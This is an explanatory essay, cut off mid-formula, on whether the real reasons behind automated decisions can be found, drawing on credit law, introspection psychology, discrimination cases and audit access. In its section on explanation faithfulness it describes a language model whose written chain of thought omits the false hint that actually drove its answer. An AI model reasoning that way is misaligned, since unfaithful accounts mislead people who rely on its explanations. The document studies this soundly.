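# Whether automated systems can reveal the true reasons behind their decisions

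## What counts as the true reason for a decision

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make or recommend decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, whom to shortlist for a job, or when to release a prisoner on parole. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether people can discover the real reasons behind these decisions. Human decision-makers can hide their motives, and often do not know them. Engineers can copy a program, rerun it on the same case, alter it and inspect its workings, so some scholars infer that a program's reasons should be easier to establish than a person's. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as a reason.

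### Three answers to one question

Imagine a woman applies to a bank for a car loan and the bank's software rejects her application. The software adds up risk points for the items on her application form, and the bank turns down anyone with more than 100. She has 118. Her postcode accounts for 30 of them and her credit card balances, which are close to their limits, for 5. The rest come from her income, her time in her job and other items on the form. She asks the bank why it refused her.

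The bank could tell her what affected her score, mainly the postcode. An *operative factor* is anything that affected a decision, even if nobody mentions it or it would not justify the decision.

She might then ask why a postcode should carry 30 points. The number came from a program that the bank's engineers had trained on records of old loans to predict which borrowers would miss three payments in a row, and no one at the bank picked it. Borrowers from her district had missed payments more often than most. The system's *objective*, the quantity its training optimised, was accurate prediction of missed payments, and the postcode got its points because it made those predictions more accurate.

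Or she may be asking why the bank bought the software. Suppose its managers earn little on small loans and bought it to make fewer of them, having seen that a limit of 100 points would exclude most small borrowers. The *maker's aim*, which is what the people who built, bought or deployed a system wanted it to achieve, was to turn away customers like her. All three answers can be true together, and someone who knows one may still be wrong about the others. For example, nobody could work out the managers' view of small loans from her points total.

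In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023) makes a similar point with a refused mortgage. The lender tells the applicant that her lack of long-term loan history made the difference, which may be accurate and gives her something to act on. But loan history might count because it indicates responsible use of credit, or merely because it correlates with affluence, and Taylor thinks a test of affluence is arguably less fair and more likely to entrench inequality. She finds the same ambiguity when a video site recommends a conspiracy film because it resembles what the viewer watched before. The site might use similarity because viewers in general like more of the same, or because people who watch conspiracy films are especially prone to binge-watching, which is profitable for the site.

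### Cause, justification and motive

Suppose the bank writes to the woman that it refused her because her card balances were too close to their limits. The balances really are that high, and a careful loan officer could well refuse someone for that reason. The letter therefore contains a decent *justification*, a reason offered to show that a decision is right. But it is false as an account of what happened, because she was 18 points over the limit and the balances contributed only 5. If the bank's staff knew about the postcode and wrote about balances to conceal it, the stated reason is a *pretext*. If they used a poor method for picking reasons from a list, nobody lied, but the letter is just as wrong about the cause.

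Philosophers of action made these distinctions for people long before anyone needed them for software. Maria Alvarez, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which the person acting takes to favour it and acts on. A government may have a good reason to tax sugary drinks, such as reducing child obesity, but impose the tax because some ministers own shares in a company that sells low-sugar ones. She adds explanatory reasons, using Othello as an example. He kills Desdemona for her infidelity, which never took place, so the killing is explained by the fact that he believes she was unfaithful. Software can similarly act on something false. If the woman's credit file contains a default that belongs to a stranger with the same name, the entry is an operative factor in the decision to refuse her,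 even though the default was not hers.

US law on credit refusals is largely about operative factors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that a lender's stated reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. The lender need not explain how or why the factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. A lender can therefore comply fully without mentioning its own aims or the system's training objective. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, connect the accuracy requirement with the law's purpose of discouraging discrimination, since a lender free to misreport could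 name an innocuous factor when a protected characteristic had decided the case. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on the subject, one of which had stated that the duty covers complex algorithms, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty still stands.

Scholars disagree about whether a machine can have a motive of its own. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use "motivating reasons" in a thin, functional sense, to mean the information that plays a certain role in determining a system's output. In this sense the postcode was the software's reason for refusing the loan, which does not imply that the software was aware of anything or reasoned in any rich sense. Taylor doubts that asking for a system's reasons makes sense at all, and compares it to asking a cloud why it rained. She allows at most that a system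 has reasons "by proxy", those of the company that uses it. The two sides disagree about what it takes for an agent to see something as counting in favour of an action, but they could agree on every fact about the loan. An investigator can find out which information shaped the score, what the engineers trained the system to do and what the managers wanted without deciding whether any of it counts as a machine's motive.

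### Four kinds of system

How hard it is to find those things out depends a good deal on the kind of program.

In a *rule-based program*, people write every condition by hand. A bank's programmers might write a condition that refuses any applicant who has declared bankruptcy. Anyone who can read the code can then name the factor that caused such a refusal, though the bank would have to explain why it wanted the condition. The CFPB requires lenders to disclose the specific factor behind this kind of automatic refusal.

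A *trained predictor*, like the one in the loan case, really involves two programs. One is the training procedure, which the engineers write. They supply past cases, each with a *label*, the recorded outcome that the system is to predict (here, whether the borrower missed three payments), and the procedure adjusts a set of numerical weights until the predictions fit the labels as closely as it can make them. The other program is the scoring rule that comes out. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum,

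s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where the x's are the applicant's details and the w's are the weights. The objective is explicit in the training procedure, and the points for each postcode are in the scoring rule. Some of the inputs may be *proxies*, measured quantities that stand in for something else, as a postcode can for ethnicity. Nobody has to intend this. It is enough that the two go together in the records.

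A *neural network* is a trained predictor made of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, applies a simple function to the result and passes it on. The numbers that the network computes between a particular input and its output are its *activations*. Engineers can record all of them, but people still call these systems opaque. Buijsman (2026) explains in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that there are too many operations for anyone to survey, and that no single one has a meaning that a person can readily interpret. Baum and colleagues distinguish three possibilities that look alike from outside. A network may contain nothing that resembles a process of weighing reasons, it may contain such a process spread across too many units for investigators to find, or investigators may find the process but be unable to understand it. *Interpretability*, the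 degree to which a person can understand what a system computes and why it gives a particular output, would be low in all three cases, though better tools would help only in some of them.

A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text and then, usually, to answer questions and carry out tasks. It writes one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Many models write out some reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, and that the perimeter is therefore 30 cm. This looks like a record of how the model reached 30, and may partly be one, because the model computes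 its answer from input that includes those steps. On hard problems, it may be unable to reach the answer without them. But the model computes every word using internal activations that do not appear in the text, and the answer may depend more on them than on the written steps.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports the operative factors, and *plausible* if it sounds right to the person who reads it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which takes the distinction from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, stresses that a fluent and persuasive explanation can miss the computations that influenced the output. The bank's letter about card balances is plausible but unfaithful. If the age of the woman's car had decided the matter, a letter saying so would have been faithful, though it might have struck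 her as absurd.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a chain of thought to be faithful, and the conditions carry over to other explanations.

- *Causal relevance.* Each stated step has to matter to the result. If one can replace a step with its negation and the model still gives the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence.* The conclusion has to rest on the stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false hint to the triangle problem, that the three sides sum to 32 cm. A model might copy the 32 into its last step and never mention the hint. Its account of the geometry would be correct up to that point and would not be why it answered 32.
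- *Completeness.* The explanation has to include every factor that was critical to the result. A letter that mentioned the woman's income and job but omitted the postcode would fail here, even if income and job had both added to her score.
- *Soundness.* The reasoning has to meet the relevant standards of correctness, such as logic or legal constraints.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues call it "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason badly, but then describe all four conditions as jointly necessary. An explanation of what caused a decision doesn't need to be sound. If a model refuses borrowers for a silly reason, a faithful report will give that reason. Soundness matters more to someone who wants a model whose reasoning people can follow and endorse, which returns to the question of justification.

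An explanation can be complete without listing everything. Barez and colleagues ask for a correct *causal abstraction*, a simplified model of the computation that keeps the causally important parts and the relations between them. People explain their own actions in much the same way. Baum and colleagues point out that someone may act on many considerations and cite only one or two, and the explanation is just as good as long as those contributed to the action and were the most relevant. The bank could leave out an item that added 2 points to the woman's score, but it would have to mention the postcode.

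A short explanation can still obscure the role a factor played. In an example from Baum and colleagues, hiring software advises against a candidate whose mother bribed the university to admit her. Without the bribe, the software would have recommended her. A manager who learns only this cannot tell whether the bribe counted against her as a sign of bad character or merely cancelled the credit for her degree, and he might agree with only one of these reasons. Some explanations omit or blur more than others, which is a reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) does, again following Jacovi and Goldberg.

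*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness by prediction rather than by cause. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. This is easier to test, since testers can compare observers' guesses with and without the explanation, but it can also accept explanations that name the wrong cause. If people in the woman's district seldom own their homes, "the bank refuses tenants" would help an observer predict the bank's decisions even though the software never looks at home ownership. The test would reveal the error only if it included tenants from other districts, so the result depends heavily on which related inputs the testers choose.

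Shanklin and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable, because requiring an explanation to be accurate does not settle what it claims. In their example, a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to a score, but neither adds anything without the other, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. One common method splits the joint effect equally, 2 to each, so a letter with room for two reasons would name missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy card use would take off the full 4, more than correcting anything the letter mentions. If the card figure were a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by their share of responsibility for the score and ranking them by what a single correction would change are both accurate about the model, and Shanklin and colleagues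 think the purpose of the explanation has to decide between them. That purpose can settle some choices. For loan refusals, they favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, because the applicant needs to know where she fell short.

### Levels of access

What an investigator can establish also depends on how much of the system its owner lets her see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels. With *black-box access* she can send inputs and observe outputs, which is enough for a counterfactual test, in which she changes one input, holds the rest fixed and sees whether the decision changes. *Grey-box access* adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words. With *white-box access* she can inspect the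 activations and other internals, and can retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues allow that black-box access sometimes includes the chain of thought, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, counts the chain of thought as deeper access. It reports that most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025. The woman in the loan case has less than black-box access, because she has seen one output for one input and the bank will not let her run the form again with a different postcode.

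None of these levels includes the training data, the training code or the company's documents. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls access to such material "outside-the-box". An investigator would need this access to look for the managers' wish to make fewer small loans, because she could read every weight in the scoring rule without finding that wish.

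## How far people's own motives can be found out

A loan officer who gives a false reason for turning someone down may be lying or mistaken. He may know that he disliked the applicant's accent, but write that her card balances were too high. An email or a colleague's testimony could then expose him, because he knows the truth and may have told someone. Or he may honestly believe that the balances decided it, although he has approved the same balances for people he liked. In that case he does not know his own motive, so he has nothing to confess, and his papers would contain only the reason he believes. Psychologists have argued for almost fifty years about how common this second case is, and the answer partly determines how much easier it is to find a machine's reasons than a person's.

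### Whether people know why they chose

*Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the experiment, carried out in shops, that started the argument. Interviewers posing as consumer researchers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned its position when asked to explain their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

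In another of their studies, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then did what looked like a separate task, naming things such as a detergent. Students who had memorised "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected answer doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

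People also named causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson ran a power saw outside a room where students were watching a documentary, and the noise made no detectable difference to how they rated the film. Yet 55% of those who heard it reported that it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, using the same common-sense theories they would apply to a stranger, rather than finding the reasons by introspection. As evidence, they point out that people who had only read a description of an experiment made much the same mistakes about it as the participants. Explanations reached this way are often right, because common sense is often right about why people do things, but the person giving one has no special authority.

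The researchers acknowledged the limits of their studies. They had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. The hidden cue may have been only one of several causes, so a student who named a different cause could have been right that it mattered more. Some people may also have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have made them look silly.

*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014), a critical review of this research, goes further and argues that the shoppers were right. People usually inspect a row of goods from left to right. If they compare each pair of stockings with the one before and prefer the new pair whenever it is no worse, they will end up with the pair on the far right, even though they considered only quality. Newell and Shanks compare this with someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she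 saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had influenced her unconsciously.

This defends the shoppers' honesty better than their accuracy. The pair they chose was no better than the others, and they would have chosen a different pair if the interviewer had laid the stockings out in a different order. Position therefore affected their choice, however it did so. A job applicant who lost out to an equally good candidate because the other was interviewed last would want to know that the order had mattered, even if the panel had thought only about merit. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking experiment, argues that sceptics have looked for the wrong thing, because introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, not its psychological causes. That may be a good defence of introspection, but someone who asks why she was refused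 often wants to know the causes.

Another objection is that the experiment was bound to produce invented reasons. In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review, a philosopher points out that nobody can have a good reason for preferring one of four identical objects, so any reason a shopper gave was going to be wrong. People may report their reasons very reliably when they have some. The philosopher concedes that this would be hard to test, because an experimenter would need to know independently what the person's reason was. The philosopher also counts hard cases, where the considerations do not clearly favour either side, as poor conditions for introspection. Unfortunately, those are the cases that people tend to dispute. The runner-up for a job is more likely to demand to know why they were rejected than an applicant with no relevant qualifications.

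Research on experts comes closer to such decisions. Psychologists have an expert judge many cases, fit a weighted sum, much like the bank's scoring rule, to the judgements, and compare its weights with those the expert claims to use. Newell and Shanks describe a study of 13 stockbrokers in which the correlation between the fitted and claimed weights was only 0.34, which they attribute partly to poor methods. In another study, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw twelve charts of weights, including their own, and picked the three that seemed closest. They included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. In a third study, participants who rated their reliance on each piece of information immediately after each prediction were fairly accurate. So people have limited insight into their own judgements,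 but more if they are asked immediately.

Sher and Winkielman (2014) argue that Newell and Shanks's review understates the evidence for unconscious influences, and that the way the mind is built makes it likely that there will be gaps between what people do and what they can report. Unconscious influences are also hard to verify, a problem alluded to in the title of Uhlmann's commentary, *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*. To show that an influence was unconscious, a researcher has to show that the person was unaware of it, but a better questionnaire might always have detected some awareness.

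### Reasons made up afterwards

A Swedish experiment avoided some of these problems by changing the outcome instead of the cause. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for an explanation. In three of the 15 trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other one. Participants noticed the swap at the time in about 13% of these trials, or about a quarter if we include those who later said they had suspected something. When they didn't notice, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. These explanations were about as detailed and confident as those for their real choices, and some mentioned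 features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had.

The trick is good evidence that people can sincerely give reasons for a choice without consulting what led to it, but weaker evidence that they are wrong about why they made their actual choices. As Peters (2022) points out in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, the people who missed the switch never had the chance to explain their original choice. Little was at stake for them, and a recruiter would be more likely to notice if the wrong candidate arrived for work.

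In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) found something closer to a hidden motive. Participants assessed a male or female applicant for police chief who was either streetwise with little formal education, or well educated with little street experience. They changed their view of what the job needed, rather than judging the man more streetwise or better educated than a woman with the same record. They rated education as more important when the man had it than when he lacked it, but did not do this for the woman. When the job was a professorship in women's studies, the adjustments favoured the woman. In a further experiment, participants committed to criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, and the bias disappeared.

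The applicants were fictional and the samples were modest, so the size of the effect in real hiring is uncertain. But the bias would be hard to catch. If asked why the woman had not got the job, a participant would say that she lacked education, which was true, and that the job required it, which he believed. Someone could detect the bias only by comparing his answer with what he would have required of a man in the same position.

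### How courts look for motives

Judges dealt with hidden motives long before these experiments, and they developed methods that do not depend on a confession. The main American method comes from McDonnell Douglas v. Green, a 1973 Supreme Court case. The aircraft manufacturer had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, who then took part in a protest that used stalled cars to block the roads to its plant. When the company advertised for mechanics, Green applied, and it rejected him, citing the protest.

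The Court set out three stages for such cases. First, the applicant must show that he belongs to a racial minority, that he was qualified for an open job, that the employer rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications. This rules out the most common innocent explanations. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the rejection. Finally, the applicant can try to show that this reason is a pretext. The Court suggested that Green look for white employees whom the company had kept or rehired after they did something comparably serious. Green lost when the case went back to the lower courts, which accepted that the protest was the real reason.

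Evidence about comparable employees is useful whether or not the employer is lying. If a manager forgives white protesters and not Black ones, race has affected his decisions, even if he sincerely believes that he cares only about the protest. In other respects the law assumes that people know their own minds. Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins (1989) concerned a woman refused a partnership at an accounting firm. Four justices said that sex motivates such a decision if the employer, asked for its reasons at the moment of deciding, would truthfully have said that one of them was that the candidate was a woman. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants might have answered that question honestly without mentioning the candidate's sex.

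Exposing a false reason doesn't reveal the true one. In St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks (1993), a halfway house had dismissed Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander, supposedly for breaking rules. The trial judge rejected that explanation and found that Hicks's superiors had been trying to get rid of him, but thought their hostility might have been personal rather than racial. The Supreme Court held that a judge who rejects the employer's reason may infer discrimination but does not have to, so Hicks still had to prove that the real reason was his race.

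Courts are reluctant to question government officials about their motives, and deliberately leave some unexamined to protect the officials' independence. United States v. Morgan (1941) arose from an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that set maximum charges at the Kansas City stockyards. A lower court had let lawyers question the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court said this should never have happened. Nobody may question a judge about how he reached a verdict, and the Court thought an official making a similar decision deserved the same respect. Thirty years later, in Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe, it allowed an exception where there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

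Department of Commerce v. New York (2019) concerned a decision by Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, to ask people on the 2020 census whether they were citizens. Ross said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that the voting-rights explanation came late. His staff had looked for another department to request the question, and Ross had eventually approached the Attorney General himself. The Supreme Court concluded that the explanation "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to the Commerce Department.

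The Court held in the same judgment that the evidence Ross had made it reasonable to ask about citizenship. He could have offered an adequate justification, but the one he gave was not his real reason. The Court did not find out what his real reason was, and did not need to. The Supreme Court had blocked an order for Ross to testify, so the challengers used emails and memos to uncover the pretext. Searching documents can expose concealment, at least when the people involved write things down, but it would have revealed much less if Ross had misunderstood his own motives.

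### What matched applications reveal

Economists can study employers without relying on what they say, by sending out fictitious job applications, randomly varying one detail, and counting the replies. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent almost 5,000 CVs in response to newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applications with names typical of white Americans received a callback 9.65% of the time, and those with names typical of Black Americans 6.45%. Since the names were assigned at random, differences in the rest of the CV cannot explain the gap.

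For a much larger study, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the country's biggest companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average. Each company received up to about a thousand applications, so the researchers could also compare companies, and they found wide variation. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method in which only about one in twenty of the companies identified should be there by mistake.

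These are counterfactual tests on people, and they show more firmly than any interview could that a factor affected the decision. But a name can suggest social class as well as race, so some of the gap may reflect snobbery, and studies with different sets of names have produced different results. The tests also measure only callbacks, the first stage of hiring. And they don't show why the name mattered, because the counts would be the same whether a recruiter disliked Black people, assumed that they make worse employees, or felt vaguely less enthusiastic about the CV without knowing that the name had anything to do with it.

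Matched-application tests also cannot explain any one rejection. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, employers ignored about 94 of every 100 applications with Black names, but they also ignored about 90 of every 100 with white names. If no employer favoured Black names, then the name decided about 3 of those 94 rejections, but the results do not show which 3. Even when an employer called Emily and ignored Lakisha, the reason might be chance, since their CVs differed in other ways and recruiters are inconsistent from hour to hour. To find out, someone would have to take the recruiter back to the moment when she read Lakisha's CV, change the name, and let her read it afresh. Nobody can do that with a person, but it is much easier with software, and researchers have already run matched-application tests on language models. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms could make discrimination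 easier to prove than it has been with human employers.

### Whether machines face a double standard

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that it may seem unfair to complain that machines are opaque when people are so hard to read. Proposals for regulating software often call for access to its internal workings, but nobody asks a judge for a record of her neural activity. She explains her decision by her beliefs and aims, and these reasons may be rationalisations. Judges sometimes decide on a fair outcome first and then look for a precedent. Appeal courts seldom overturn trial judges' findings about which witnesses to believe. The paper also quotes a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-dressed young person than for an unshaven, dishevelled one.

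They conclude that software should give the kind of explanation that people give. An insurer's program might tell a driver which factors raised his premium, or that he would have qualified for the cheapest rate if he had driven less at night. Scrutiny should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine is deciding. But they think it would probably be right to hold machines to a stricter standard if they become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there would be little point in adopting them otherwise.

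In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) offer a psychological reason why people so readily apply the double standard. They asked roughly 1,200 people recruited online to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood a decision process. Some were asked about a human decision-maker and others about an algorithm doing the same job. Half of the participants first had to explain in detail how the decision was made.

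| Decision | Human, before explaining | Algorithm, before explaining | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a defendant will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing video interviews for a job | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing disease from a scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

In experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues, people thought they understood a judge, a recruiter and a radiologist much better than algorithms, until they tried to explain what these professionals did. The researchers think participants had imagined how they would make the decision themselves and assumed the professional did the same. In a second experiment, people's ratings of their own understanding correlated at 0.76 with their ratings for a judge, but at only 0.48 with their ratings for an algorithm. In a third, participants who first had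 to describe how they differed from a radiologist did not overestimate their understanding of the radiologist more than their understanding of the algorithm.

The experiments show that people are overconfident about their understanding of human decisions. They do not show that human and algorithmic decisions are equally opaque, because they measured how well people felt they understood the decisions, not whether they were right. In the recruiting case, even after trying to explain the decisions, participants rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.8 points higher than that of the algorithm, and some of that gap may be justified.

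A more basic problem with using human explanations as the benchmark is that inaccurate reasons do not become acceptable just because people often give them. The US rule on credit refusals requires accurate reasons whether a loan officer or a program made the decision. That is a single standard, as Zerilli and colleagues want, but it is stricter than what they think people usually achieve. One could respond to the psychological evidence by asking more of human decision-makers, for example by making them fix their criteria before they see the candidates, as Uhlmann and Cohen did.

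Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for machines in two kinds of situation. One is where the design is at fault, as with the Boeing 737 Max that crashed on Lion Air Flight 610, killing 189 people. The aircraft's stability software relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. Investigators most needed to know that one faulty sensor could bring the plane down. A humanlike explanation, that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it, leaves this out. Engineers can examine and change such a design, which they can't do with a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people's greater control over machines makes them more responsible for what machines do.

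The argument is convincing for accidents, and it counters a claim by Zerilli and colleagues that nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. It applies less obviously to a refused loan, where nothing may have malfunctioned. Still, if we can find out more about a machine with little effort than anyone could find out about a person, the limits on what we can learn about people are a poor reason not to examine the machine.

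Günther and Kasirzadeh call their other situation a "proper black box", a system that gives investigators no access to anything they could describe as its reasons. Suppose that a network recognises dogs in photographs using a feature that multiplies and divides the values of several pixels. Nobody can translate this into a belief such as "dogs have four legs". A second program might supply an approximate translation, but nobody could check whether it was faithful without access to the network's real reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that investigators must then explain the system's design instead. It is not clear how much this would achieve. A description of the layers and weights would be accurate, but a rejected applicant could not learn from it why she was rejected. If no humanlike explanation is available for an important decision, that seems a reason to use a different system more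 than a reason to publish the design of this one.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing the point, that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy. This may be one of the better grounds for treating them differently. In Morgan, the Supreme Court said that lawyers should never have questioned the Secretary about his thinking. Such questions can be informative, but the Court wanted to protect the independence of officials like him. A program has no comparable independence to protect, although the company that owns it may have trade secrets.

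In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that machines are no more opaque than people, but argues that their hidden processes are harder to predict. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so even their hidden processes are fairly predictable, and human racism will continue to take familiar forms. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals, so they could discriminate in ways that nobody has thought to look for. Hill probably overstates how alike people are, since Kline, Rose and Walters found considerable differences between employers. But an investigator of human employers at least knows which prejudices to test for, and is less certain what to test for in a new AI system.

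Peters disputes the premise that Hill grants. He thinks that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than automated ones, because giving a reason is also a commitment. A recruiter who says that she rejected someone for lack of experience may be wrong about her reason. But her colleagues will call her inconsistent if she hires an equally inexperienced candidate the next week, so she will tend to make experience count from then on. Giving the explanation makes it a better guide to her later decisions. Software that explains another program's decisions has no such effect. If it reports that a program rated a prisoner as dangerous because of his age, when the program really used his ethnicity, the report will be just as wrong about the next prisoner unless a programmer intervenes.

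When participants in the photograph experiments chose again later, they tended to pick the face they had been tricked into defending. In another study, researchers misled people about how they had rated a political statement, and the change in their attitudes was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

This does not help the first candidate. Someone who asks why she was rejected usually wants to know about that decision, and Peters accepts that a commitment cannot change the cause of a decision already made. It is also unclear how binding such commitments are. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants changed their criteria to suit the applicant, and someone who does this can give each candidate a reason that sounds consistent. Peters argues that people usually do live up to their stated reasons, since others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But others may not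 see enough decisions to notice. A single candidate sees only one, whereas Kline, Rose and Walters needed tens of thousands of applications to show which employers treated similar people differently.

Peters's argument is strongest where colleagues can compare many decisions and object, as they might in a hospital or an appeal court. Zerilli and colleagues concede a similar point about committees, whose members must defend their views to one another, though they note that publicity about a case can prejudice juries as well as judges. Peters's contrast between people and machines also doesn't hold for all machines. He has in mind a program that explains the decisions of a separate program but cannot alter it. Engineers can instead use the stated reason as the decision rule, which then binds every later decision more reliably than a recruiter's promise. A reason that a language model writes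 down before it decides can also affect the decision, though not necessarily in the way the words suggest.

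## What a system's design shows about its makers' aims

Engineers who build software to rank job applicants must choose a recorded outcome to train it to predict, whereas a recruiter can say she wants "good workers" without deciding what she means. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that this explicit choice should make discrimination easier to prove when an algorithm is involved, provided that the law requires companies to keep the relevant material.

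### The choices that builders have to make

Kleinberg and colleagues divide a trained predictor into two programs, a training procedure called the *trainer* and the scoring rule it produces, called the *screener*. People choose what to predict, which inputs to offer and which past cases to learn from, and the trainer then works out the weights from the data. If left-handed and right-handed police officers have done equally well in the past, the trainer will ignore handedness, whatever the engineers think of left-handed people. On this argument, the screener can't add bias of its own, so investigators should look at the choices people made before training began.

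The outcome that a hiring system's makers choose to predict can change who gets hired. A police department could train its software to predict how many arrests a recruit will make or how well the recruit will get on with local people, and each choice would lead it to hire different officers. A data-entry firm could predict hours at work instead of the amount of data entered, which might count against women who have more to do at home. Predicting a human judgement, such as the firm's past hiring decisions, is especially risky because the software will reproduce any prejudice in them.

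The choice of inputs can also favour one group. An employer might look up the rankings of four-year colleges, which white students attend at higher rates, but not those of two-year colleges. Or it might record which high school each applicant went to but not how they did there, so the software couldn't recognise someone who had excelled at a bad school.

The past cases used to train a system can also be skewed, deliberately or not. A firm that wanted to avoid minority workers could hire the least productive minority applicants for a while and train its software on their records. The records can also be skewed without a plan. If a manager feels threatened by competent women and hires only the women who interviewed badly, the firm's records will make women look less productive than they are.

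Outsiders who have all this material can repeat the training themselves. If they get a much more accurate screener, the firm's engineers either did a poor job or interfered with the result. Outsiders can also give the trainer invented data in which Black applicants are the more productive group, and see whether the resulting screener still prefers white ones. They can check whether another outcome in the firm's records would have produced a smaller gap, and whether competitors collect different inputs. Kleinberg and colleagues say that none of these comparisons would prove discrimination by itself, but an unusual choice would suggest it. They accept that people often can't tell what a program will do without running it, but none of these tests requires anyone to understand the code.

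These tests show the effects of the design choices. To find out why someone made them, Kleinberg and colleagues would compare the design with the firm's other records. Suppose a firm trained its software to predict punctuality, knowing that this would exclude many women, and says in court that it values punctuality most. If it has ignored punctuality for years in its performance reviews and promotions, its explanation will look false. The challengers in the census case exposed Wilbur Ross's pretext in a similar way. In both cases the incriminating evidence is in the paperwork, but the software helps by committing the firm to a specific claim that the paperwork can contradict.

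### Dividing a gap between groups

Kleinberg and colleagues also give a formula for dividing a difference in scores among its sources. Let D(v) stand for the average of some quantity v in the advantaged group minus its average in the disadvantaged group. Four quantities matter:

- f is how productive people really are.
- g is the outcome that the engineers chose to predict.
- h∘r is the score that an ideal rule would give using only the inputs the engineers collected.
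- t∘r is the score that the trained screener actually gives.

The gap in scores is then

D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)].

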